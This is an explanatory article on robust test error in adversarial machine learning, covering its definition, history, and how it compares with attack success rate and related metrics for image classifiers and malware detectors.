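# Robust test error: counting misclassified and successfully attacked examples together

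## What robust test error measures

Robust test error is the share of test examples that a classifier gets wrong, either unaltered or after an attacker has changed them within set limits. It is used in adversarial robustness, the part of machine learning that studies inputs altered to make a model fail. Researchers developed the measure while working on image classifiers, and images are still the most common case.

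A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For CIFAR-10, a long-standing benchmark of small colour photographs, the list has ten labels (airplane, cat, truck and so on), and each input is a 32-by-32 image with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network typically computes a confidence for every label and returns the label with the highest one. Researchers evaluate the network on a test set, a collection of labelled examples it was not trained on. The share it misclassifies is its clean error, where "clean" means that the examples are unmodified. Clean accuracy is one minus the clean error.

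A network with low clean error can still be extremely fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks mislabel images they had labelled correctly by adding changes almost too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was far less damaging. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, accuracy was still 51% after they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable. Changes of about 0.06, designed to fool the particular network, reduced accuracy to zero.

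More modern networks can fail just as completely. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean error of 5.22%. When an attacker may shift each colour value by about 3% of its range, the network gets every image wrong, so its robust test error is 100%.

### Threat model, norm and budget

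Any measure of error under attack needs a threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. Researchers usually allow all changes up to a maximum size, measured by a norm. This maximum is called the perturbation budget and written ε.

The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single number in the input moves. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square all the movements, add them up and take the root. (Some papers also use L1, the sum of the movements, or L0, the count of numbers that moved at all.)

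Salvatore and colleagues call 8/255 in the L-infinity norm the most common budget for CIFAR. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because the altered input must still be a valid image.

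*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It also ranks CIFAR-10 models under the L2 norm with ε = 0.5. With that L2 budget, an attacker could change a single colour value by half its range, or every value by a little over two steps. The L-infinity budget allows a change of eight steps to every value, which has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and ε.

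According to Croce and colleagues, the field settled on thresholds small enough that no allowed change should alter the true label. The threshold depends on the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They argued that this was fair because each pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits. On colour photographs the usual threshold is about an eighth of that. Norms are also only a crude measure of what people notice, since a slight rotation of a picture can be a very large change in L2 or L-infinity. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

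### The definition

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, write robust test error for a test set of N examples as

$$\mathrm{RErr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\;\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\big]$$

Robust test error is the fraction of test examples that the model misclassifies under at least one change of size at most ε, including no change.

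In the formula, $x_n$ is the nth test example, $y_n$ is its true label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $f(x_n+\delta)$ is the label the classifier gives to the altered example. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true, which here means the label is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is taken over every change whose size, in the chosen norm $p$, is at most ε, so it equals 1 if any allowed change produces a wrong label, even if all the others fail. The sum counts the examples whose maximum is 1, and dividing by N gives their share of the test set.

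The perturbation $\delta = 0$ has size zero, so it is allowed under any budget. An example that the classifier already gets wrong therefore scores 1 without any attack, and clean mistakes count toward the total. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust error is never below clean error, and that the two are equal when ε = 0. Raising ε only adds candidates to the search, so robust test error can never fall as the budget grows.

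The budget has to be small because the label $y_n$ stays fixed while $x_n$ moves. A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows what happens when the budget is too large. The inputs are points on a line divided into strips of width ε, whose true labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a clean error of zero. But a move of ε carries any point into a neighbouring strip, where the classifier correctly gives the other label, and the formula counts this as an error. Its robust error is therefore 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, and no change to the input affects its answer, so its robust error is 50%. Zhang and colleagues use the example to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the true label in it changes within the budget, which the thresholds on real images are supposed to prevent.

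Theoretical papers usually define robust error over the whole population from which the test examples come. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust classification error as the probability that a randomly drawn example has an allowed alteration that the classifier mislabels. The maximum of the indicator is 1 exactly when such an alteration exists, so the share of test examples that have one estimates this probability.

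The same paper shows why robust error should be measured on test images. Its CIFAR-10 network could fit the training images almost perfectly even when they were attacked, but it reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images.

Robust accuracy, which is one minus robust test error, is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, including no change. Papers report either one. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10 for their training method, TRADES. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) gives the same result as a robust test error of 43.4%, and says the error rises to 50.6% if training continues to convergence.

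### Finding the maximum

For a linear classifier the maximum has an exact answer. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the classifier returns the sign of $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights, one per pixel. The most harmful L-infinity change moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. Together these moves shift the score towards the wrong side by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Leaving aside the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, an example therefore survives every attack if, and only if,

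$$y\,(w^\top x + b) > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

and computing robust test error is a matter of counting the examples that miss this mark. Goodfellow and colleagues used this worst-case change on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's clean error was 1.6%; at ε = 0.25 the error was 99%. The arithmetic makes the collapse less surprising. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a quarter-unit push on each of them shifts the score by 196 times the average absolute weight, although no single pixel has moved far.

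There is no comparably easy way to compute the maximum for deep networks. Croce and colleagues point out that exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Researchers therefore search for the maximum with attacks, algorithms that look for a harmful change within the budget. A successful attack shows that such a change exists for that example, but a failed one doesn't rule out that a better attack would succeed, so a robust test error measured this way can be too low but never too high.

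### Where the measure came from

In the earliest work, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a wrong label, without setting a budget. They reported the average distortion needed to bring a network's accuracy to 0%. They also measured something closer to an error rate by feeding images altered to fool one network to other networks, which got between 2% and 87% of them wrong.

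Goodfellow and colleagues fixed ε in advance and reported the error on the perturbed test set, which is essentially the modern procedure. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered examples, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. However, they used a quick one-step attack, and their results show that 17.9% was below the maximum possible error at that ε, because the newly trained network misclassified 19.6% of the digits altered to attack the original network.

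Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the maximum at the centre. They proposed to choose the network's parameters θ so as to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $L$ is the loss, a graded score of how wrong the network is. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. This gave attacks and defences a common target, and it made plain that earlier attacks were attempts, of varying quality, at the same inner maximum. Take the expression inside the outer minimum, put the right-or-wrong indicator in place of the loss, average over a test set, and the result is robust test error. Their best networks kept about 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

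The name settled gradually. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses the term "robust error" for a guarantee that no L-infinity attack within the budget could push an MNIST network's error above 5.8%. Schmidt and colleagues formally defined the measure in 2018 and used the phrase "robust test error" in a figure caption. Their paper is one of three from that year that Zhang and colleagues credit for the definition. By 2020, Stutz and colleagues described the measure as widely used, citing Mądry's group as its source.

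Robust test error is still in use. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) defines it by name in a study of networks that learn by imitating a robust "teacher" network. The experiments illustrate why the measure is useful. Networks whose teacher was confident even on the hardest training images averaged 84.3% clean accuracy, and those with a more hesitant teacher averaged 85.1%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the averages were 40.7% and 50.6%. The difference in error was therefore less than one point on clean images but about ten points under attack.

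*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on robust test error for a simplified version of the transformer networks common in image recognition. The bound rises with the attack budget, and at a budget of zero it matches the paper's bound on clean error, as the definition requires.

Benchmarks tend to report robust accuracy instead of robust test error. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, each with its clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports a worst case for each image over four attacks and the clean prediction, which explicitly includes the unperturbed image.

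Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call robust accuracy the main metric for evaluating robustness but object to reporting it at a single ε. They prefer to plot it as a curve over all budgets, which starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. Two models' curves can cross, so the model that looks more robust at the usual budget may be less robust at a larger one. When they raised ε above the leaderboard's usual L2 value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved five or more places in the ranking.

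## Why clean mistakes and successful attacks are counted together

One could object that robust test error should leave out clean mistakes and count only the damage that attacks do. When a network mistakes a frog for a deer in an unmodified photograph, there has been no attack, and the clean error already counts the mistake.

Many papers report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified clean examples that an attack turns into errors. Usage varies, though, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the same name for a share of all examples, including clean mistakes. The success rate and robust test error can rank the same models very differently.

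### The attacker who does nothing

The main argument for counting clean mistakes is that an attacker wants a wrong label, and an input that the model already mislabels provides one without any changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critique of how researchers were evaluating defences, describes this as the test set attack, in which the attacker leaves the input unchanged and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Every defence that the critique surveyed was open to this attack because every one had some clean error. It also cites eleven papers whose defences increased the clean error, which made those networks easier targets for this attack than undefended ones.

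An attacker who can keep trying does even better. If the model mislabels a share $c$ of ordinary inputs and the attacker submits such inputs at random, finding the first error takes $1/c$ tries on average, or about 19 tries at a clean error of 5.2% and about 8 at 12.9%.

People do attack systems this way. The critique collected tweets from users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, and found that some had fooled it with plain photographs of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Fooling the app required no expertise in machine learning, which these users presumably didn't have.

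*MagNet* (Meng, 2017), which proposes a defence that screens and repairs inputs before they reach a classifier, takes the opposite view. It excludes naturally occurring inputs that the classifier gets wrong from its definition of adversarial examples, for two reasons. Such mistakes are traditionally considered test errors, which reflect poor generalisation, and finding them by brute force is laborious because people would have to collect and label large numbers of natural examples.

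The first reason is mostly about vocabulary. One can reserve the term "adversarial example" for altered inputs and still include clean mistakes in an error rate. Meng's own rule for judging a defence requires it to label normal examples correctly. The second reason has more substance, but it concerns the work of building a large collection of errors. An attacker may need only one error and usually knows the right label for their own input, as the author of a piece of malware does.

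Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagrees with part of it in a section of his own. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The one-step attack from his 2014 paper predictably finds an error near almost any image on most undefended networks. A clean mistake that turns up once in 19 tries is much less convenient for an attacker. This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of error distinguishable, but an attacker still has no reason to pass up an input that already fails.

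### Splitting the count in two

Zhang and colleagues made the distinction exact in their 2019 paper. They define the boundary error as the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches from one label to another. An allowed change can carry such an example across. They then write

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

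Their setting has two labels, but the reasoning works for any number if "boundary error" means the share of examples that the model gets right and some allowed change breaks. Sort a test set of $N$ examples into three bins:

- $W$ examples that the model gets wrong without any attack;
- $B$ examples that it gets right but that some allowed change breaks;
- $H$ examples that it gets right and that hold under every allowed change.

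Each example falls into exactly one bin, so $W+B+H=N$. Clean error is $W/N$ and boundary error is $B/N$. Robust error is their sum, $(W+B)/N$.

The attack success rate uses the same bins with a different denominator. It leaves out the first bin and divides the broken examples by all those that were right to begin with:

$$s = \frac{B}{B+H} = \frac{B}{N-W}$$

Write $c$ for the clean error $W/N$. Then $B/N = (1-c)\,s$, and substituting this for the boundary error gives

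$$\text{robust error} = c + (1-c)\,s$$

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of the other 900. The clean error is 10% and the boundary error is 30%, so the robust error is 40%. The attack success rate is 300/900, or 33.3%, and the identity gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.333 = 0.40.

Attacks can only estimate $B$ and $H$, but the identity still holds for the measured values if the robust error and the success rate come from the same attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) write accuracy under attack as clean accuracy × (1 − success rate). They attack only the images that the model classifies correctly. This matters because attacking a misclassified image sometimes changes its label to the right one, as *The Impact of Scaling Training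 Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out.

Zhang and colleagues also use the split for training. Counts of right and wrong answers don't give a training algorithm any slope to follow, so they replace both parts with a smooth penalty $\phi$. Their classifier computes a score $f(X)$ whose sign is the label, the true label $Y$ is +1 or −1, and TRADES looks for the $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)\;+\;\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

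The first term is large when the score disagrees with the true label. The second does not use the true label, and is large when some allowed change pulls the score towards the other side. The number λ sets the balance, with a smaller λ putting more weight on the second term. In the paper's toy problem of alternating strips, the solution approaches the perfectly accurate classifier as λ grows to infinity. As λ shrinks to zero, the model is trained for stability alone, and the solution approaches a classifier that answers "positive" whatever the input.

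Some theoretical work suggests that the two parts of the sum are linked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes earlier work on a synthetic, high-dimensional dataset in which any nonzero clean error, even one below one in a hundred million, let an adversary reliably find errors. Networks trained on that data were close to the best L2 robustness that their clean error permitted, so making them much more robust required reducing the clean error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain such results intuitively by noting that in many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any region of reasonable size, including the region where the classifier is wrong. But *Motivating the Rules of the Game* concedes that nobody has shown such a tight link for image datasets. In practice, networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 usually have a higher clean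 error but a much lower boundary error than ordinary networks.

### The constant classifier

A classifier that labels every image "truck" has a clean error of 90% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because it is right only about the trucks. No change to an image affects its answer, so its boundary error is zero and its attack success rate is 0%, the best possible score. Its robust test error is still 90%, because that measure includes the images it misclassifies without an attack.

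The same case caused difficulty for an early attempt to define robustness for classifiers in general. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, start from the robustness radius, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that receives a different label. They note that only a constant classifier could have a minimum radius at every possible input, so they consider only inputs drawn from the data distribution and define robustness as the share of those inputs whose radius is at least $r$.

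A constant classifier still scores 100% on that definition. So Wang and colleagues add a second condition, that the predicted label be correct, and call the share of examples that meet both conditions astuteness. Astuteness is the same as robust accuracy, apart from a technicality about changes of size exactly $r$. They argue that it is the more appropriate measure for anyone who cares about both accuracy and robustness.

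Their main subject, the nearest-neighbour classifier, goes wrong in the opposite way. In its simplest form it gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose that labels are slightly noisy, so that at every point 95% of examples belong to one class and 5% to the other. With unlimited training data, this classifier's clean accuracy approaches

$$1 - 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 90.5\%$$

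which looks respectable. But the training data then contain examples of both classes arbitrarily close to every input, and Wang and colleagues prove that the robustness radius shrinks to zero. However small the budget, robust error approaches 100%. The clean error of 9.5% gives no hint of this, just as the constant classifier's success rate of 0% gives no hint that it is useless.

### A reversal on the RobustBench leaderboard

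The disagreement also arises outside contrived cases like the constant classifier. One example is the CIFAR-10 table at RobustBench, which ranks models by robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget. In April 2026 the table had 99 entries, each with its clean accuracy and its best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure that any accepted evaluation had found. The table does not list success rates, so the figures below are calculated from the two accuracies using the identity, with the constant classifier added for comparison.

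| Model | Place | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust test error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top model | 1 | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% | 21.3% |
| Tenth-placed model | 10 | 7.56% | 25.13% | 32.69% | 27.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 79 | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% | 49.5% |
| Verifiably robust model | 92 | 55.27% | 12.09% | 67.36% | 27.0% |
| Standard training | 99 | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100% | 100% |
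| Always "truck" | – | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The model in 92nd place is a small five-layer network, trained so that its designers could prove its robustness mathematically. It classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and 32.64% under attack, so attacks succeed on 27.0% of the images it gets right when clean. If models were ranked by lowest attack success rate, it would rise to 11th, ahead of the model that RobustBench lists tenth. That model classifies 67.31% of images correctly under attack, more than twice as many.

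This network would rank first by boundary error alone. Attacks cause it to misclassify 12.09% of all test images that it had classified correctly, compared with 19.97% for the leader, but the leader classified far more images correctly before the attacks.

Out of every 10,000 test images, the network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 8,714 correctly without an attack and 4,404 under attack. The verifiably robust network classifies 4,473 and 3,264 correctly. Mądry's network is more accurate in both cases, but the attack success rate against it is much higher, at 49.5% compared with 27.0%. This is because the attack removes 4,310 of its 8,714 correct answers and only 1,209 of the other network's 4,473.

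Even among strong models, the attack success rate can be lower for the less accurate model. The eighth-placed model has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, and the twelfth-placed model has 88.74% and 66.10%. The eighth is more accurate with and without an attack, yet the attack success rate is 28.5% against it and 25.5% against the twelfth. Attack success rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model, because the model with the lower rate can have fewer correct answers in both conditions.

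The 92nd-ranked model's score is, however, the most trustworthy in the table above. Its designers proved that at least 32.24% of the test images remain correctly classified under every allowed change, so a better attack could raise its robust error by at most 0.4 points. The top-ranked model's score has no such guarantee.

Robust test error also produces an odd ranking at the bottom of the table. The constant classifier's robust accuracy is 10%, which would place it 94th, above six trained networks. One of those six is the ordinary network that labels almost 95% of clean images correctly, and few people would deploy the constant classifier instead. The combined count includes the constant classifier's clean mistakes, but it also assumes that an attacker targets every input.

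### The case for the success rate

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, give the clearest reason to prefer the success rate. Models differ in clean accuracy, they write, so robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy as much as on a model's "intrinsic robustness". If two models have clean accuracies of 95% and 85%, and an attack succeeds on a fifth of the images each one classifies correctly, their robust accuracies are 76% and 68%. The eight-point difference comes entirely from clean accuracy, but someone studying resistance to attacks could easily conclude that the first model has a better defence.

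The success rate also suits the question Djilani and colleagues studied, which was how well black-box attacks work against modern defences. These attacks have no access to the target's internal parameters. On an undefended ResNet-50 network, the TREMBA attack succeeded 89.6% of the time at a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded 3.6% of the time, the older MI-FGSM attack 1.7%, and the Square attack 16.1%. Adding the defended network's clean mistakes to each of the last three figures would make the differences between attacks harder to see, because the same mistakes would make up most of each total.

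The order of the attacks wouldn't change, though. For a single model, $c$ is fixed, and $c + (1-c)s$ rises in a straight line with $s$. Any attack with a higher success rate therefore also produces a higher robust error. The two measures can only disagree when $c$ varies, which is to say when someone compares models. (Djilani and colleagues print a formula that counts any change of prediction, and they note that it equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with perfect clean accuracy.)

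Success rates are also hard to compare between models because clean accuracy determines which examples the attacker gets to try. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, computes success rates on "model-specific clean-correct samples". On RobustBench, the leader faces attacks on 93.68% of the test images and the verifiably robust network on 44.73%. The images that a weak network gets right are probably the easier ones, with a large, clear object in the middle, and these may well be harder to attack.

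Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and model B classifies 50 correctly, all of them among A's 90. An attack succeeds against both models on the same 10 of those 50 images, and against A on 20 of its other 40. B does no better than A on any image, and A withstands the attack on 20 images that B misclassifies even without an attack. But the attack's success rate is 33% against A (30 of 90) and 20% against B (10 of 50), which makes B look considerably more robust.

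### Attacking only what every model gets right

One remedy is to test every model on the same examples. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) did this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* to compare nine versions of a detector for malicious Windows programs, one undefended and eight trained to resist attacks. The detector flags a file if its score passes a threshold. Li and colleagues set each version's threshold separately to give the same false-alarm rate on harmless files, either 0.5%, 1% or 2%. Each version then detected a different set of malware, and they considered attack success rates over those different sets misleading. They therefore attacked only the common malware set, the samples that all nine versions detected at the given false-alarm rate.

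In the constructed case above, the common set is B's 50 images, and both models have a success rate of 20% on it. Using the common set removes the spurious advantage, but it also removes A's real advantage, because the 40 images that only A labels correctly are no longer in the test.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest detector dominates their common set and that only the most confidently detected malware remains in it. At the strictest false-alarm rate, the common set for September 2024 had only 54 of that month's 1,337 malware samples. The largest set had 541 of the 1,210 samples collected in November. Adding a tenth version with poor detection would shrink the set and could change the attack success rates for the other nine, even though those nine had not changed. Success rates on a common set are therefore hard to compare between papers.

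The larger problem is that the common set leaves out malware that a detector misses without any attack. Li and colleagues therefore separately report the share of unmodified malware that each version detects. Their results show why this is needed. One of their attacks, MalGuise, rewrites parts of a program without changing what it does. It evaded the undefended detector 13% of the time on average. Two versions trained against MalGuise reduced this to 5% and 3%. The 3% version looks like the best of the three by evasion rate, but its detection of unmodified malware fell by 32 to 44 points, compared with at most 4 points for the 5% version.

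A rough calculation puts the two figures back together. Suppose the undefended detector catches 80 of every 100 unmodified samples, and suppose the common-set success rates hold for everything a detector catches. (They may not, since the common set contains the most confident detections.) Under attack:

- the undefended detector still catches 80 × 0.87, or about 70;
- the version with the 5% success rate catches at least 76 × 0.95, or about 72;
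- the version with the 3% success rate catches at most 48 × 0.97, or about 47.

On these assumptions, the version with the lowest attack success rate lets through more malware than the detector with no defence. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by weighing their separate figures, and call the extra training behind that version counterproductive.

### Weighting the two parts

The combined count treats the attacker as always present, and clean error treats the attacker as always absent. Goodfellow considers both assumptions unrealistic in most cases, one too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. The split suggests an obvious middle course. If an attacker is behind a share $p$ of the inputs, and the rest are ordinary, the expected error is

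$$(1-p)\,c + p\,(c+b) = c + p\,b$$

where $b$ is the boundary error. Clean mistakes count in full whatever $p$ is, because they happen with or without an attacker. Only the boundary error depends on how often attacks occur. Robust test error is the case $p=1$.

This formula gives the share of inputs that attackers must supply before a defence makes up for its extra clean mistakes. In the RobustBench figures, the top model's clean error is 1.10 points higher than the ordinary network's, and its boundary error is 74.81 points lower. It therefore makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than 1.10/74.81, or about 1.5%, of the inputs. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the break-even point is about 15%. The verifiably robust network needs attackers to supply 61% of inputs to beat the ordinary network, and no value of $p$ makes it better than the top model. The classifier that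 always answers "truck" beats the ordinary network only if attackers supply more than 89% of the inputs.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game* reproduces a comparison of this kind between an undefended network and two defended networks, ALP and M-PGD. ALP was a better choice than the undefended network if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. At every frequency of attack, either ALP or the undefended network had a lower expected error than M-PGD, even though M-PGD was more accurate than ALP on clean images and more robust than the undefended network.

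Such a comparison requires two numbers for each model, and clean accuracy and robust accuracy are enough. The boundary error is the difference between them, and the success rate is that difference divided by clean accuracy. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, reports clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate. Readers cannot recover either accuracy from the success rate alone.

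## Which changes of label count as errors

An attack can also change the label that a model gives to an image it already misclassifies. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then produces one altered version of each image. The model misclassifies the altered versions of 300 of those 850 images. Of the 150 images it originally got wrong, it now gets 20 right, gives 50 a different wrong label and gives 80 the same wrong label as before.

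The table shows how four common measures count each case. The error on the perturbed set is the share of altered images that the model misclassifies. "Left out" means the image is in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

| Answer before → after the attack | Images | Robust test error | Error on the perturbed set | Attack success rate | Prediction-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 550 | no | no | no | no |
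| Right → wrong | 300 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong → same wrong label | 80 | yes | yes | left out | no |
| Wrong → another wrong label | 50 | yes | yes | left out | yes |
| Wrong → right | 20 | yes | no | left out | yes |
| Result | 1,000 | 450/1,000 = 45% | 430/1,000 = 43% | 300/850 = 35.3% | 370/1,000 = 37% |

The four measures treat the 850 images that the model first classified correctly in the same way. A stronger attack might cause errors on some of the 550 that are still classified correctly, which would raise all four results. The measures differ only in how they treat the 150 images that the model got wrong before the attack. Robust test error includes all 150, and the attack success rate includes none. The error on the perturbed set includes the 130 that are still wrong, and the prediction-change rate includes the 70 whose label changed, whether the new label is right or wrong.

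For a single attack, neither the error on the perturbed set nor the prediction-change rate can exceed robust test error. The error on the perturbed set is lower by the share of examples that switch from wrong to right, here 2 points, and the prediction-change rate is lower by the share whose wrong answers stay the same, here 8 points. The attack success rate can be higher or lower than the prediction-change rate. If the attack had left all 150 wrong answers unchanged, the prediction-change rate would have been 30%, below the success rate of 35.3%.

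The names of these measures do not reliably show what they count. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software library, defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of initially correct examples that stay correct. For the model above, this is 550/850, or 64.7%, whereas its robust accuracy is 55% and its plain accuracy on the perturbed set is 57%.

### Wrong-to-right switches

The 20 corrected images still count as robust errors because the model misclassifies the originals, and the attacker can leave them unaltered. Evaluators can count them correctly by marking every misclassified clean image as an error before the attack starts.

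A weak attack can seem to improve a model if the mistakes it corrects are no longer counted as errors. If a mild blur turned 5 of the 850 right answers wrong and 20 of the 150 wrong answers right, the error on the perturbed set would be 13.5%, lower than the clean error of 15%. The robust test error would be 15.5%.

Someone could also look for such corrections on purpose. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) studies "hypocritical examples", which are misclassified inputs changed slightly so that the model classifies them correctly. The paper found them easy to produce, and warns that a "false friend" could use them to make a flawed model pass its checks. Plain accuracy on a test set altered this way would be badly inflated. Robust test error would be unaffected as long as the evaluator also had the original images.

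*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* measured how much these switches matter in practice. For some attacks the study had only the altered images, so it could not tell which originals a model had classified correctly. It therefore estimated the attack success rate from two accuracies, taking the clean one from a similar set of images:

$$s_{\text{approx}} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy on the perturbed set}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

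To check the estimate, the study applied it to 36 models and 19 attacks for which it had both versions of every image. Over the 684 combinations, the estimate was on average 3.09 percentage points below the true success rate, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. The authors blame wrong-to-right switches, and the algebra supports them. Let $R$ be the number of images that the model first gets right, $b$ the number that the attack breaks and $g$ the number that it corrects. The model then gets $R-b+g$ altered images right, so

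$$s_{\text{approx}} = \frac{R-(R-b+g)}{R} = \frac{b}{R}-\frac{g}{R}$$

The true success rate is $b/R$, and the estimate falls short by exactly $g/R$. In the 1,000-image example it gives 280/850, or 32.9%, which is 20/850 too low. When both accuracies come from the same images, nothing else can cause a gap. (The formula is exact if robust accuracy, which counts the corrected images as errors, replaces accuracy on the perturbed set.)

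The study's attacks probably make such switches more common than usual. They include geometric masks and pasted objects, and they don't use the model's gradients to push predictions away from the true label, so an alteration can accidentally lead the model to the right answer. The study found that the estimate still ranked models consistently, but its average error of 3 points is too large for comparing two models with similar results.

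### Counting every change of prediction

The prediction-change rate is often called the "fooling rate" or "fooling ratio". *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) searched for a single change that would fool a network when added to almost any image. It reported the fooling ratio as the proportion of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images whose predicted label changed. This measure suits a paper about how easily one fixed change can disturb a network, and it doesn't require the true labels.

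The prediction-change rate is a worse measure of harm. In the 1,000-image example, 70 of the 370 changes affect answers that were already wrong, and 20 of those 70 are improvements. The rate also omits the 80 images on which the model makes the same mistake before and after the attack. Because only clean mistakes can be omitted this way, the rate is lower than robust test error by at most the clean error. The choice of measure therefore hardly matters for a model with a clean error of 1%, but at 15% it can change the result by up to 15 percentage points.

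### Attacks with a chosen target

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label. Suppose the attacker in the example wants every image classified as "truck". Of the 850 images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, 85 show trucks, and the evaluator leaves these out because "truck" is their correct label. If 90 of the 300 broken images come out as "truck", the targeted success rate is 90/765, or 11.8%. The other 210 broken images count as failed attacks, although the model misclassifies them all.

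Evaluators need to choose the starting images for a targeted attack carefully. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) define a targeted adversarial example as an input within the budget that receives the target label. If the target is "truck", this definition literally includes any image that the model labeled "truck" before the attack, even a real truck. The choice of target also matters because some pairs of classes are much easier to confuse than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that evaluators should distinguish the average over all pairs of original and target class from the result for the hardest pair.

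A low targeted success rate is weak evidence of robustness because, for any one target, it leaves out every attack that produced a different wrong label. An evaluator could try all nine wrong labels on each CIFAR-10 image and count the image as broken if any attempt succeeded, but that would be the ordinary untargeted count. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeted attacks needed only slightly larger L2 changes than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as image resolution rose.

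### When the true label changes

All of these measures assume that an image keeps its true label under attack. If an allowed change turned a picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog, a model that answered "dog" would be right, but its answer would still add to the robust test error.

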